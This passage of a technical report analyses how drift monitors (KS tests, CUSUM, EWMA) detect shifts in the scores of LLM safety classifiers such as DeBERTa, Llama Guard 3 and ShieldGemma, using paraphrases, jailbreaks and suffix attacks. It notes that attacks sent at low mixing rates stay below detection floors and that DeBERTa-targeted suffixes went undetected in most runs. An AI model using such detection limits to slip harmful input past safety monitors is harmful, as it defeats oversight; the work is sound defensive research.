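Going from 100 false alarms a day to one a month means making them 3,000 times rarer. The threshold can rise by much less than 3,000-fold, because the chance of a large gap falls very quickly as the gap grows. For w = 100 and n = 500, extrapolating with the formula gives an increase in h from 0.187 to about 0.29. This estimate is rough, and an operator would need at least 30 million shift-free inputs to check it directly, because a smaller sample would be expected to contain less than one false alarm.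 Cobb and colleagues found that an earlier method for a different statistic, which also relied on a formula for very high thresholds, was significantly miscalibrated in practice.

### Calibrating to an average run length

For a monitor that runs continuously, a more useful target is the average run length, which is the expected number of inputs before the first false alarm when there is no shift. Cobb and colleagues call it the expected runtime. A 5% chance of a false alarm per 500 inputs corresponds to an average run length of about 9,700 inputs if false alarms are equally likely at every input. At a million inputs a day, one false alarm a month corresponds to an average run length of 30 million inputs.

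The average does not determine when false alarms happen. Cobb and colleagues point out that a detector with overlapping windows and a fixed threshold can't raise an alarm until its first window is full. A false alarm is then more likely over roughly the next w inputs than afterwards. The first window is entirely new, but each later window shares nearly all its scores with earlier windows that stayed below the threshold, so it is likely to stay below it too. An alarm soon after start-up is therefore weaker evidence of a shift than the same alarm a week later.

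They aim instead for the same false-alarm probability at every step, so the chance of a false alarm in the next hour does not depend on how long the monitor has been running. If this probability is α, the average run length is 1/α. A monitor that has an average run length of 30 million inputs and receives a million inputs a day would then have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in any given week.

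Setting a fixed threshold so that a single comparison exceeds it with probability α does not produce the average run length the operator intended. If comparisons were independent, a 5% test would raise a false alarm every 20 inputs on average. Because successive windows overlap, false alarms are rarer than that, although the chance of one during a stream is still far above 5%. The true average run length is therefore longer than intended, by an unknown amount. According to Cobb and colleagues, one earlier method that ignored the overlap, and was also too cautious about the size of the reference, often had run lengths orders of magnitude above the target. Such a high threshold delays the detection of real changes.

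Their solution is a threshold that changes over the first w comparisons. They developed it for MMD, the statistic that compares samples with several numbers per item, but the procedure works for any measure of distance, including D:

1. From N stored scores, draw 2w − 1 at random to serve as a simulated stream, and use the remaining N − 2w + 1 as the reference. Repeat this many times.
2. Compute D for the first full window of every simulated stream. Set the first threshold so that a share α of the streams exceeds it.
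3. Discard the streams that exceeded it. Compute D for the next window of the remaining ones, and set the second threshold so that a share α of these exceeds it.
4. Continue until there are w thresholds. Use the last one for every later comparison.

Discarding streams that have already raised an alarm accounts for the overlap between windows, because each threshold then applies only to monitors that have not yet raised one. The thresholds can stop changing after w comparisons because the current window then shares no scores with the first. The simulated streams also share no scores with their references, which removes the bias that such sharing would cause.

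In operation, the monitor uses a reference of the same reduced size. With 500 stored scores and a window of 100, the reference has 301 scores, and the critical value for one comparison rises only from 0.149 to 0.157.

The simulated streams are short, at 199 inputs for a window of 100, so the procedure needs much less data than calibrating on full-length null streams, but it needs many simulations. For an average run length of 10,000, only one simulated stream in 10,000 should exceed the threshold at each step, so 100,000 simulations would leave about ten streams above each threshold. That is manageable because D is quick to compute, but a run length of 30 million would take hundreds of millions of simulations. An operator with that much traffic could compute D once every 100 inputs, which would reduce the number of comparisons a hundredfold but delay some alarms by up to 99 inputs.

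Cobb and colleagues report that the method achieves the chosen run length accurately and keeps the false-alarm rate constant over time. They assume that inputs are independent, and drawing the stored scores in random order builds that assumption into the thresholds. If live traffic arrives in clusters of similar prompts, a window will differ from the reference more often than the simulations predict, and the actual run length will fall below the target. Some other tests limit false alarms over any length of time without null streams, but they also require assumptions about normal traffic.

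## Detection delay and the smallest shift that can be found

Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer, but the monitor then needs more shifted inputs before D exceeds h. A short calculation gives the number of shifted inputs needed and the weakest shift the monitor can reliably detect.

### From the threshold to the delay

The detection delay depends on how differently the classifier scores normal and shifted inputs. The score separation, Δ, measures this difference as the KS distance between the two full score distributions. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when a single cut-off separates the two kinds of input perfectly.

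Suppose the traffic changes suddenly and every later input is shifted. After k such inputs, a window of w scores holds k shifted scores and w − k normal ones, so on average its cumulative curve is a mixture:

F_window(x) ≈ (1 − k/w) F_normal(x) + (k/w) F_shifted(x)

The reference curve is close to F_normal(x). Subtracting it leaves (k/w) × (F_shifted(x) − F_normal(x)), so the largest gap is

D ≈ (k/w) Δ

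The monitor raises an alarm once D exceeds h, which gives a detection delay of about

k ≈ wh / Δ

The delay is 21 inputs with a window of 100, an assumed Δ of 0.9, and Leong's threshold of 0.187 for a reference of 500 scores. That threshold may be somewhat too low, as explained earlier. A threshold between 0.20 and 0.23 would give a delay of 22 to 26 inputs.

Often only part of the traffic changes. The mixing rate, π, is the share of inputs that come from the shifted distribution after the shift begins (the onset). Once the whole window lies after the onset, D settles near πΔ, so it stays below the threshold unless π is greater than h/Δ, which is 21% in this example. When π is above that minimum, the delay is about wh/(πΔ), or 42 inputs at 50% mixing and 69 at 30%.

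In each of these cases, the monitor needs 21 shifted inputs within 100 consecutive inputs. An attacker who sends one harmful prompt in every ten inputs adds a gap of only about 0.09, however long the attack lasts.

The floor is not a sharp limit, because sampling noise sometimes pushes D over the threshold. Suppose that 95% of normal scores and 5% of shifted scores are at or below some value, which makes Δ 0.9. At 15% mixing, an average of 81.5 of the 100 scores in the window are at or below that value, a gap of 0.135. The count typically varies by about four in either direction. In roughly one window in ten it is 76 or lower, which is enough for an alarm, and a long stream provides many chances for this to happen.

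Leong's test with gradually arriving paraphrases is consistent with this. With the threshold from 500-input null streams, the monitor detected 57% of the test streams at 15% mixing and all of them at 25%. With the threshold from 200 null streams of 800 inputs, it detected 33% at 15% mixing and 93% at 25%. At 30% mixing, it detected every stream with either threshold. The same noise also causes false alarms, so an operator can't reduce the smallest detectable shift simply by waiting longer.

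Making false alarms very rare increases both the detection delay and the floor. For a service with a million inputs a day, one false alarm a month needs a threshold of roughly 0.29, by the earlier estimate. The delay for a complete shift then rises from 21 inputs to 32, which hardly matters at that volume. But the floor rises to 32%, so the monitor can no longer reliably detect shifts affecting between 21% and 32% of inputs. Halving the score separation Δ to 0.45 at the original threshold has a similar effect, doubling the delay to 42 inputs and the floor to 42%.

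### Gradual onsets

Real shifts are rarely sudden. In Leong's experiment, which used a DeBERTa classifier, the share of paraphrases rose to its final level over 50 inputs. The delays below come from a version of the experiment that also ran another detector, a betting test, on the same streams.

If the share of shifted inputs rises in a straight line from 0 to π over the first 50 inputs, those inputs contain about 25π shifted ones, and each later input adds π on average. The alarm still needs about 20.8 shifted inputs in the window. At 100% mixing (π = 1), the window reaches that count before the ramp ends, after t inputs, where t²/100 = 20.8. At the lower mixing rates, it reaches that count after the ramp ends, when π(t − 25) = 20.8.

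| Final mixing rate | Delay from the formula | Measured mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46 | 45.1 |
| 50% | 67 | 60.9 |
| 30% | 94 | 71.5 |

*Window of 100, reference of 500, h = 0.187, assumed Δ = 0.9*

The formula predicts the delay almost exactly for the complete shift but overestimates it by 23 inputs at 30% mixing. Sampling noise probably explains most of the difference. The formula gives the point at which the average D reaches the threshold, whereas the monitor raises an alarm the first time the actual D exceeds it. Around the time of the alarm, D typically varies by about 0.04 from its average. At 100% mixing, D is rising by about 0.008 per input, so a random excess of 0.04 brings the alarm forward by only five inputs. At 30%, D rises by about 0.003 per input, and the same excess brings the alarm forward by 15. The slower rise also keeps D just below the threshold for longer,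 where a small fluctuation can trigger the alarm.

The agreement at 100% mixing is probably partly luck, since noise should make that alarm earlier too. We assumed Δ = 0.9. With Δ = 0.8, the formula gives delays of 48, 72 and 103 inputs, and all three measured delays are shorter, as we'd expect with noise.

Reference size made a large difference in this test. At 30% mixing, a monitor with a reference of 100 scores detected the shift in 4 of 10 streams, while one with a reference of 500 detected it in all 10. This agrees with the theory, since the thresholds of 0.292 and 0.187 put the detection floors at 32% and 21% mixing for a Δ of 0.9, and 30% lies between them. In an extended run of 30 streams, the counts were 13 and 30, but 20 of those streams resampled the same scores and add little independent evidence.

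For a ramp longer than the window, D depends on the average mixing rate over the last w inputs, which lags behind the current rate by half a window. If the rate rises by ρ per input, the alarm comes after about

t ≈ w/2 + h / (ρΔ)

Leong compared ramps of 50 and 200 inputs using the smaller reference. The mean delay was 94 inputs on the short ramp and 210 on the long one, where the monitor detected the shift in nine of ten streams. If both ramps ended at 50% mixing, the formulas give delays of 90 and 180 inputs for Δ = 0.9, or 98 and 196 for Δ = 0.8. This is another sign that 0.9 may be a little high for these prompts.

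If the final mixing rate is above the detection floor, a slow change only delays the alarm here, whereas it can keep KSWIN from detecting the shift at all.

### Choosing the window length

In Leong's main experiment, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the mean detection delay was 39.7 inputs with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. Among the 315 pairs of runs with a valid detection at both sizes, the shorter window detected the shift 7.1 inputs sooner on average (95% interval 5.4 to 8.7). The shorter window also raised slightly more false alarms.

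Doubling the window increased the measured delay by only 15% because it also lowered the threshold. The number of shifted inputs needed for detection is proportional to the window length times the threshold, w × h. With the two thresholds quoted earlier, this product rises by 12%, from 100 × 0.292 = 29.2 to 200 × 0.163 = 32.6. The two increases are close, but this is only a rough check because the thresholds belong to different classifiers.

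The larger window would probably add more delay in continuous use than it did in the experiment, where the longer warm-up at w = 200 left fewer comparisons and so lowered the threshold. With the critical values for a single comparison, 0.192 and 0.136, which don't include this effect, w × h rises by 41%.

A longer window lets the test detect smaller shifts. The table below gives thresholds scaled from 0.187 by √(1/w + 1/n), the sample-size term in the critical-value formula. These thresholds are rough, and an operator would still need to calibrate each one on null streams.

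| Window size w | Delay, n = 500 | Floor, n = 500 | Delay, n = 5,000 | Floor, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 28% | 13 | 27% |
| 100 | 21 | 21% | 19 | 19% |
| 200 | 32 | 16% | 27 | 14% |
| 500 | 60 | 12% | 44 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 104 | 10% | 66 | 7% |

*Approximate delay in inputs for a sudden, complete shift, and the lowest mixing rate that brings the average D to the threshold, for Δ = 0.9*

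A shift at 15% mixing is too small for a window of 100 to detect reliably, so the monitor detects it only when random variation pushes the test statistic over the threshold. With a window of 500 and a reference of 500, it would detect the shift after about 400 inputs. A larger reference is most useful with long windows, because extending the window to 1,000 scores adds little precision if the reference has only 500.

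Choosing a window size involves the same trade-off in nuclear fuel monitoring. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) applies a sliding-window KS test to duration and power measurements, and notes that a small window shortens the delay but gives a less accurate cumulative curve and more false alarms. The false alarms increase if the threshold stays fixed. If the operator recalibrates the threshold for each window size, the false-alarm rate stays about the same, but the smallest shift that a small window can detect is larger.

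An operator could also run two monitors, one with a short window for sudden changes and one with a long window for weak changes. Using two monitors raises the chance of a false alarm, so each needs a slightly higher threshold. The operator can set these thresholds by running both monitors on the same null streams.

### CUSUM and EWMA

The KS monitor discards each score after w inputs, so evidence of a weak shift never builds up beyond one window, even if the shift continues for thousands of inputs. Factory quality control has long had methods for detecting small, persistent changes. The best known are the cumulative sum (CUSUM) and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA).

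CUSUM first converts each score to a standardised value, z, by subtracting the mean of normal scores and dividing by their standard deviation, σ. It then updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − a)

The total starts at 0, and the detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold H. The constant a, called the allowance, pulls the total back towards 0 during normal traffic. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for a statistics package, gives this one-sided form and writes k for the allowance. This form responds only to rising scores, so detecting falling scores as well requires a second total.

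For DeBERTa, Leong measured a σ of 0.087 on normal prompts. Suppose that the mean normal score is 0.02 and shifted prompts score 0.87. With an allowance of 0.5, a typical normal score lowers the total by 0.5, while a shifted one adds (0.87 − 0.02)/0.087 − 0.5, or about 9.3. On average, the total rises whenever

π > aσ / (μ_shifted − μ_normal)

where the two μ's are the mean scores. Here the right-hand side is 5%, against 21% for the KS monitor. This floor is also soft, because several shifted inputs close together can cause an alarm at a lower mixing rate.

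EWMA is an average that gives recent scores more weight. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit the method to Roberts, who introduced it in 1959. The update, as in JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2025), is

E_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1}

where x_t is the newest score and the average starts at its target value, here the mean of normal scores. The smoothing weight λ controls how quickly old scores lose influence. With λ = 0.05, a score's weight halves about every 14 inputs. For independent scores, the long-run variance of the average is σ²λ/(2 − λ), a formula that appears in Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. With λ = 0.05, this is the same variance as for an ordinary average of 39 scores.

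So an EWMA with this setting relies on fewer recent scores than a KS monitor with a window of 100, and a long memory can't be its main advantage. The more important difference is that CUSUM and EWMA use the size of each score. The KS statistic gives a score of 0.87 no more weight than one of 0.2 if both are above nearly all the reference scores, while CUSUM treats the first as almost ten standard deviations above normal and the second as only two.

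The same property makes CUSUM and EWMA more sensitive to the few harmless prompts that score high, because each such prompt looks like a shifted input. CUSUM and EWMA can also miss a change in the shape of the distribution that leaves the mean unchanged, which a KS test can detect.

Leong compared the three detectors in a simulation of DeBERTa with paraphrased prompts. Each stream had 5,000 inputs, with shifted inputs mixed in at a constant rate between 4% and 30%. Leong used 50 null streams to set thresholds for a target false-alarm rate of 5% per stream, then ran 20 test streams at each mixing rate.

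| Detector | Lowest mixing rate with at least 80% detection | Delay at that rate | Delay at 12% mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, w = 100 | 20% | 365 | 1,421 |
| CUSUM, a = 0.5 | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 917 | 97 |

At 12% mixing, the KS monitor detected the shift in only 55% of the streams, while CUSUM detected it in all of them in a sixteenth of the time. On average, about 11 shifted inputs had arrived by the CUSUM alarm, compared with about 170 for KS. The KS result of 20% is close to the 21% floor calculated above, although the two thresholds need not be equal. The simulated CUSUM result of 4%, the lowest rate in the experiment, is also close to its theoretical floor of 5%.

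These results are promising but come from an artificial setting. Leong drew the shifted scores from a normal distribution, not from real classifier outputs, with parameters based on the measured paraphrase scores, and clipped them to the allowed range. Real scores may fall into separate groups, some near 1 and others near 0, and those near 0 would add nothing to a CUSUM. Every detector also started at the known onset, so none could raise a false alarm before the shift, as a deployed detector might.

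The false-alarm rates on the validation streams also differed, at 8% for KS, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA. This probably doesn't explain the ranking, since KS had the highest rate and still detected shifts least often. With only 20 streams per mixing rate, the boundaries are imprecise. A detection rate of 80% means 16 of the 20 streams, which is compatible with a true rate from 58% to 92%. The experiment also used only one classifier and one kind of shift.

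*A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) cites a result that, for a change in the mean of normally distributed data, even the best-tuned EWMA has an expected detection delay 23% longer than CUSUM's. In the simulation, EWMA was 10% slower than CUSUM at 12% mixing and marginally faster at 4%. That result doesn't apply directly to the simulation, because classifier scores are far from normally distributed and neither detector was optimised. An operator could reasonably choose whichever is easier to run.

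The approaches can also be combined. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) compares each new batch with a stored sample using a two-sample KS test and feeds the p-values into EWMA charts. Such a chart can respond to changes in the distribution's shape while accumulating evidence over many batches. It would still not account for how extreme the scores are, so it might not perform as well as CUSUM when a small number of very high scores enter the stream.

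### Delays in clock time

How long a delay lasts depends on the volume of traffic. The table converts some of the delays above into time for a service with a million inputs a day and one with a thousand, assuming a steady flow.

| Case | Delay in inputs | Busy service | Quiet service |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, sudden complete shift, from the formula | 21 | 2 seconds | 30 minutes |
| KS, mean in the main experiment at w = 100 | 39.7 | 3 seconds | 57 minutes |
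| KS, 20% mixing in the simulation | 365 | 32 seconds | 9 hours |
| CUSUM, 4% mixing in the simulation | 931 | 80 seconds | 22 hours |

On the quiet service, a window of 1,000 inputs would take a whole day to fill, so a short window suits sudden changes better. CUSUM can detect a weak shift within about a day if the simulation is roughly accurate. Even the longest of these delays compares well with an evaluation that waits days or weeks for labels.

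On the busy service, none of these delays matters much, because real changes rarely happen within seconds. Suppose a new style of prompt grows steadily from none of the traffic to all of it over 30 days. With a window of 100 and a threshold of 0.29, the average D reaches the threshold when the new style makes up 32% of inputs, almost ten days after it first appears. Nearly all of that delay is the time the new style's share of inputs takes to grow large enough to detect.

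A busy service can therefore use a much larger window. With 10,000 scores each in the window and the reference, the same scaling lowers the threshold to about 0.037 and the floor to 4%. The monitor would detect the new style after about 30 hours, although the window covers only 14 minutes of traffic. But a threshold that low is useful only if the score distribution of ordinary traffic varies by less than that from hour to hour.

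## How results differ between classifiers

The mean delay in Leong's main experiment was about 40 inputs overall, but it ranged from 23.5 to 93.9 depending on the classifier and the kind of shifted text. DeBERTa had the shortest delay on four kinds of text and the longest on the fifth.

### The 800 runs

Leong tested two encoders and two decoders. The encoders, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, have the same 86-million-parameter design, and Leong trained both on the public WildGuardMix dataset to separate safe prompts from harmful ones. Unlike DeBERTa, Text-Moderation had already been trained to sort text into nine moderation categories. Leong used the decoders, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's ShieldGemma (9 billion), as released.

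In each run, a classifier scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts of one shifted kind:

- paraphrases, which are harmful prompts that the language model GPT-4o had reworded
- prompts in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, which mixes in words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil
- long texts, in which Leong placed a harmful passage inside a lot of harmless writing
- jailbreaks from public collections
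- suffix attacks, which are harmful prompts followed by a string of tokens that a search program chose to lower a classifier's score

The stream switched entirely to shifted text at input 500, the onset. There were 800 runs, covering every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of text, two window lengths (100 and 200) and 20 random seeds. Each run also had a null stream of 500 harmless prompts as a control. Leong counts a run as a control-validated detection if the first alarm on the shifted stream comes at or after the onset and the monitor raises no alarm on the control.

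By this measure the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8% (95% interval 84.2% to 88.9%). If we ignore the controls, the figure is 91.5%. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, so none of the 106 failures was a missed shift. In 68 failures the first alarm came before the onset, and in 45 the monitor raised an alarm on the control. Seven runs failed in both ways.

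A complete shift should produce this result, because the whole window contains shifted text after at most 200 inputs. The 86.8% therefore mostly measures how often the monitor avoided false alarms, while the delays reflect its sensitivity.

### Delays for each combination

| Shifted text | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
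| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Suffix attacks | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

*Mean detection delay in inputs, over the control-validated detections at both window lengths*

Paraphrases took 28 to 35 inputs to detect on the encoders and 70 to 86 on the decoders. The order partly reversed for suffix attacks, which took 36.5 inputs on DeBERTa and about 28 on each decoder. The estimates for the short delays are accurate to within about four inputs, but the longest delay, for Llama Guard 3 on Singlish, has a 95% interval of 82 to 108 inputs.

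The difference between encoders and decoders doesn't fully explain this crossover, because Text-Moderation has the same design as DeBERTa but was faster on suffix attacks than on paraphrases, as the decoders were. Leong tested eight comparisons from the experiment and corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference between encoders and decoders was clear for paraphrases (adjusted p below 0.01) but not for suffix attacks (adjusted p = 0.077).

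A simpler explanation for the suffix attacks is that the search program optimised them against DeBERTa. A successful suffix lowers DeBERTa's score towards that of a harmless prompt, which shrinks the gap the monitor measures. The same suffix may have little effect on the other three classifiers, including the one with DeBERTa's design. In a separate test that used only 22 attacks that had succeeded against DeBERTa, the monitor missed the shift in DeBERTa's scores in 38 of 40 runs. Leong did not test what causes the crossover, and an experiment with suffixes optimised against each classifier in turn might well give a different ranking.

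### Score separation as an explanation

The delay formula wh/Δ may explain the slow decoder results. Using the earlier values of 29 to 33 for wh, the window length times the threshold, a delay of 70 to 94 inputs corresponds to a score separation Δ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The true separation could be lower, because sampling noise tends to trigger alarms earlier.

The shortest delays, 23.5 to 28 inputs, are below what the formula gives even for Δ = 1, the largest possible separation. Noise also explains this, because with 100 scores each in the reference and the window, D averages about 0.12 when nothing has changed, so it often needs a smaller increase to reach the threshold. Delays this short suggest a separation close to 1.

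On this reading, the decoders gave many of the paraphrases and Singlish prompts scores within the range of normal traffic. Leong did not test this, but comparing the stored scores of normal and shifted prompts would test it directly.

Leong suggests another untested explanation for the slowest combination, that Llama Guard 3's scores hardly respond to surface changes in the text. This seems inconsistent with slow detection. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so a classifier that ignored the change of wording would still give them high scores, and the monitor would detect them quickly.

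*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides independent evidence that these two decoders give low scores to a lot of harmful text. Hu ran several classifiers on the same items from public safety benchmarks and found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful ones and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. If a classifier misses half of harmful text, the gap between its cumulative curves for harmful and harmless text is at most 0.5 at its cut-off, though it may be larger at other scores. Hu attributes many of ShieldGemma's misses to its policy, which covers only four types of harm. Hu did not use Leong's prompts, so these figures are consistent with the explanation but do not test it.

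In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on three Singlish test sets. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, were 55.2, 85.9 and 94.7 out of 100. A general weakness in Singlish therefore doesn't explain the delay of 93.9 inputs, though a weakness on particular kinds of Singlish prompt might.

GPT-4o sometimes declined to reword a harmful prompt, and its refusal went into the collection as a paraphrase. This flaw allows a small check of the formula. If a classifier scores refusals like normal traffic, they add nothing to the gap, so removing them should shorten the delay by the same proportion as the texts removed. Leong removed the 9.4% of texts identified as refusals and repeated five seeds on two classifiers. For Llama Guard 3, the formula predicts a fall from 66.6 inputs to 60.3, and the measured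 delay fell to 60.8. For DeBERTa, it predicts a fall from 38.0 to 34.4, but the measured delay fell only to 37.8. DeBERTa may have given the refusals unusual scores too, but with five seeds either result could be chance.

### False-alarm rates

On the control streams, Leong measured false-alarm rates from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa, but these controls overlap with the streams used to set the thresholds. The first 500 inputs of the shifted streams provide a better check, since they are also harmless and come from a separate pool of prompts. Every shifted stream eventually raised an alarm, so the share with an early alarm is 100% minus the raw detection rate.

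| Classifier | Alarm on the control | Alarm before the onset | Control-validated detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 13.0% | 80.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 8.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 7.5% | 84.5% |

*Share of 200 runs per classifier*

The early-alarm rates vary less between classifiers and put them in a different order, with Text-Moderation moving from the lowest rate to the second highest. Their average is also higher, at 8.5% compared with 5.6% on the controls. Neither column is enough to conclude that one of these classifiers is naturally more prone to false alarms.

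Noise in the thresholds could explain the whole spread in false-alarm rates. If scores are independent and have no ties, as described earlier, four monitors with the same threshold would have the same false-alarm rate. Leong set each threshold from only 50 null streams, so the true rate can be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. All eight rates in the table are within that range.

The difference between DeBERTa and Text-Moderation on the controls was statistically significant (adjusted p below 0.01), but the comparison treats Leong's thresholds as fixed. A new calibration might reverse the order of the two monitors, and Leong did not repeat the calibration.

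The spread of each classifier's normal scores doesn't explain the rates either. The scores' standard deviation is 0.087 for DeBERTa, which had the most false alarms on the controls, and 0.144 for Llama Guard 3, which had the second fewest.

Of the 106 failed runs, 38 involved suffix attacks, almost twice the 21 that an even split would give. This is puzzling because an alarm before the onset or on the control cannot be a reaction to shifted text. Leong's program set the random order of each stream using the seed and the kind of text, but apparently not the classifier or the window length. One order that triggered false alarms could therefore make up to eight runs fail. A few such orders might explain the high number of suffix-attack failures, but Leong has not identified the cause.

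### How much of the variation is due to the classifier

Leong also split the variance in delay across the 694 valid runs by source. The classifier accounted for 24.8%, the kind of text for 23.9%, and the interaction between them for 18.6%. The remaining 32.8% was variation between runs with the same classifier and kind of text.

The detection delay for a particular classifier and type of text can differ from what their average effects predict. DeBERTa had the shortest delay overall, and suffix attacks were the fastest type of text to detect. Adding these two effects predicts a delay of about 15 inputs for DeBERTa on suffix attacks, but the measured delay was 21.4 inputs longer. Compared with predictions made the same way, ShieldGemma took 20.0 more inputs on paraphrases, and Llama Guard 3 took 16.1 fewer on suffix attacks.

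This share is uncertain. After the first five seeds, the interaction was the largest of the three effects, at 0.258, but with all 20 seeds it was the smallest. The share also depends on the 106 excluded runs, which are not a random selection. Exclusions removed 23.8% of the runs with suffix attacks, compared with 6.9% to 15.0% for the other kinds of text.

Leong tested how much the exclusions could matter by restoring the 106 runs with a delay equal to the longest one observed, twice that, or the full length of the stream. The interaction share then fell to between 0.02 and 0.03, and the unexplained share rose above 0.9.

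A fall of this kind is unsurprising. The valid delays have a mean of 43 inputs and a standard deviation of roughly 27. Setting 106 of the 800 values to 800 inputs increases the total variance almost ninetyfold, and nearly all of that variance then comes from the difference between valid and excluded runs. The real differences between combinations account for only a tiny share of it.

These substituted values are also wrong because they treat the excluded runs as extremely late detections, when the monitor had raised an alarm too early or on the control. The range of 0.02 to 0.03 is therefore a poor estimate of the interaction, but 0.186 may be biased too, because nobody knows what delays the excluded runs would have had. The reversal between DeBERTa and the decoders is better supported than any particular estimate of the interaction's share of variance.

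### A predictor that failed

The four classifiers' delays seemed predictable from their normal scores alone, before any shift occurred. Their mean delays rose with the standard deviation of their normal scores (r = 0.97, p = 0.029).

The correlation is based on only four points, which fall into two pairs. The encoders have standard deviations of 0.066 and 0.087 and mean delays of 29 to 30 inputs, while the decoders have standard deviations of about 0.14 and mean delays of 54 to 56. Any property on which the encoders resemble each other and differ from the decoders, such as the number of parameters, would give a similar correlation.

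Leong then looked for the pattern within one family by training a larger version of DeBERTa and saving it after 1, 3, 5 and 10 passes through the data. The four resulting classifiers had standard deviations from 0.109 to 0.153. Across these four and the two original encoders, the correlation was only 0.21 (p = 0.70). Leong had required in advance a correlation above 0.6 with p below 0.05, so the hypothesis failed.

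The test was weak, though. With six points, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.9. The four saved versions also come from stages of the same training process, and Leong measured their delays on one artificial shift, while the original encoders' delays came from the five kinds of text.

A better reason to doubt that a wider spread of normal scores slows detection is that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, depends only on the order of the scores. Stretching all the scores, normal and shifted, by the same factor would increase their standard deviation without changing any detection delay. A wider spread slows detection only if it makes the normal scores overlap more with the shifted ones, and we can't tell whether it does from the normal scores alone.

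The distance between the average normal embedding and the average shifted one predicted the delay no better. Its correlation with the delay was −0.09 across 12 combinations of classifier and text.

### Problems with the test texts

In all 800 runs, the stream changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful text. Any classifier that can tell harmful from harmless prompts will score the two halves of such a stream differently, even if its accuracy stays the same. The delays therefore measure how fast the monitor detects a large, artificial change in the scores, not how fast it would detect a classifier getting worse.

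In samples of 50 texts, Leong found that 14% to 20% of the paraphrases and 20% to 30% of the Singlish prompts were refusals. The decoders were slowest on these two kinds of text, so part of the gap between encoders and decoders may come from how each classifier scores a polite refusal.

The long texts have a more serious problem, because Leong's program cut every shifted text to its first 1,000 characters. The texts were 2,152 to 6,098 characters long, with the harmful passage at the beginning, middle or end, so for 200 of the 300 the classifiers received only the harmless part.

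The monitor still raised alarms quickly. If only the 100 texts with a harmful opening had scored differently from normal prompts, Δ could have been at most one third, and the formula would give a delay of almost 90 inputs. The measured delays were 24.5 inputs for DeBERTa and no more than 47.2 for any classifier. The harmless writing must also have received unusual scores, perhaps because it looked very different from the short prompts in the reference. For DeBERTa, a change in the style of harmless text was about as easy to detect as a wave of jailbreaks.

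The texts in the jailbreak condition, which Leong calls "temporal", are not in date order, and nothing shows that they were written after the classifiers were trained. Some of the 292 texts were repeated to reach 300.

The experiment is also smaller than the one Leong registered in advance. The plan had 3,600 runs, with a third window length of 500, two more kinds of test, and a second detector based on MMD. Leong ran 800, replaced one of the planned classifiers, and chose the eight comparisons after seeing the results. The number of seeds and the calibration percentile followed the plan.

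Leong did all of this work alone, and no one else appears to have repeated it. However, Leong has published the code and results, and a full rerun with the original detector code gave identical results in all 640 runs that did not involve suffix attacks. The other 160 runs could not be compared in the same way because Leong had not kept the original suffix collection.

### What an operator can tune

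Calibrating each classifier separately is well justified, though more by how the monitor works than by the measured false-alarm rates. Classifiers differ in how many tied scores they produce, and ties change the false-alarm rate at a given threshold. Each classifier already needs its own stored reference, so calibrating with null streams adds little work.

Scores from different classifiers are not interchangeable, even when both are presented as probabilities. Average calibration error measures the typical gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an error of 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 11.9 for ShieldGemma.

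Correcting that error would not make the KS monitor more sensitive. Hu reduced it by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 in six general-purpose language models by rescaling their confidence, which left the order of the scores unchanged. Such rescaling would also leave D unchanged, provided the operator applies it to both the stored reference and the new scores. If the operator rescales only the new scores, the monitor may raise an alarm even when the traffic has not changed.

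Leong did not test a separate threshold for each kind of shift, such as a lower one for paraphrases on ShieldGemma. This would probably not work, because the operator would have to know which kind of shift was coming before the monitor detected it. A lower threshold would also cause more false alarms on normal traffic.

Measuring the score separation in advance is more practical. An operator can run a few hundred known attacks through the classifier and compare their scores with the reference to find Δ for each kind of text. If Δ is around 0.4 for paraphrases, as it may be for the decoders, a monitor with a window of 100 and a threshold of 0.187 would detect paraphrases reliably only if they made up about 47% of traffic. The operator could then choose a longer window, or add a CUSUM if the high-scoring attacks have very high scores.

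## False alarms when ordinary traffic varies

In Leong's main experiment, every harmless prompt came from a single dataset, WildGuardMix. Live traffic is less uniform, with people asking for recipes, code and short stories in a mix that differs between a weekday morning and a Saturday night. The KS statistic responds to any difference between two sets of scores, so it responds to these changes even if every prompt is harmless.

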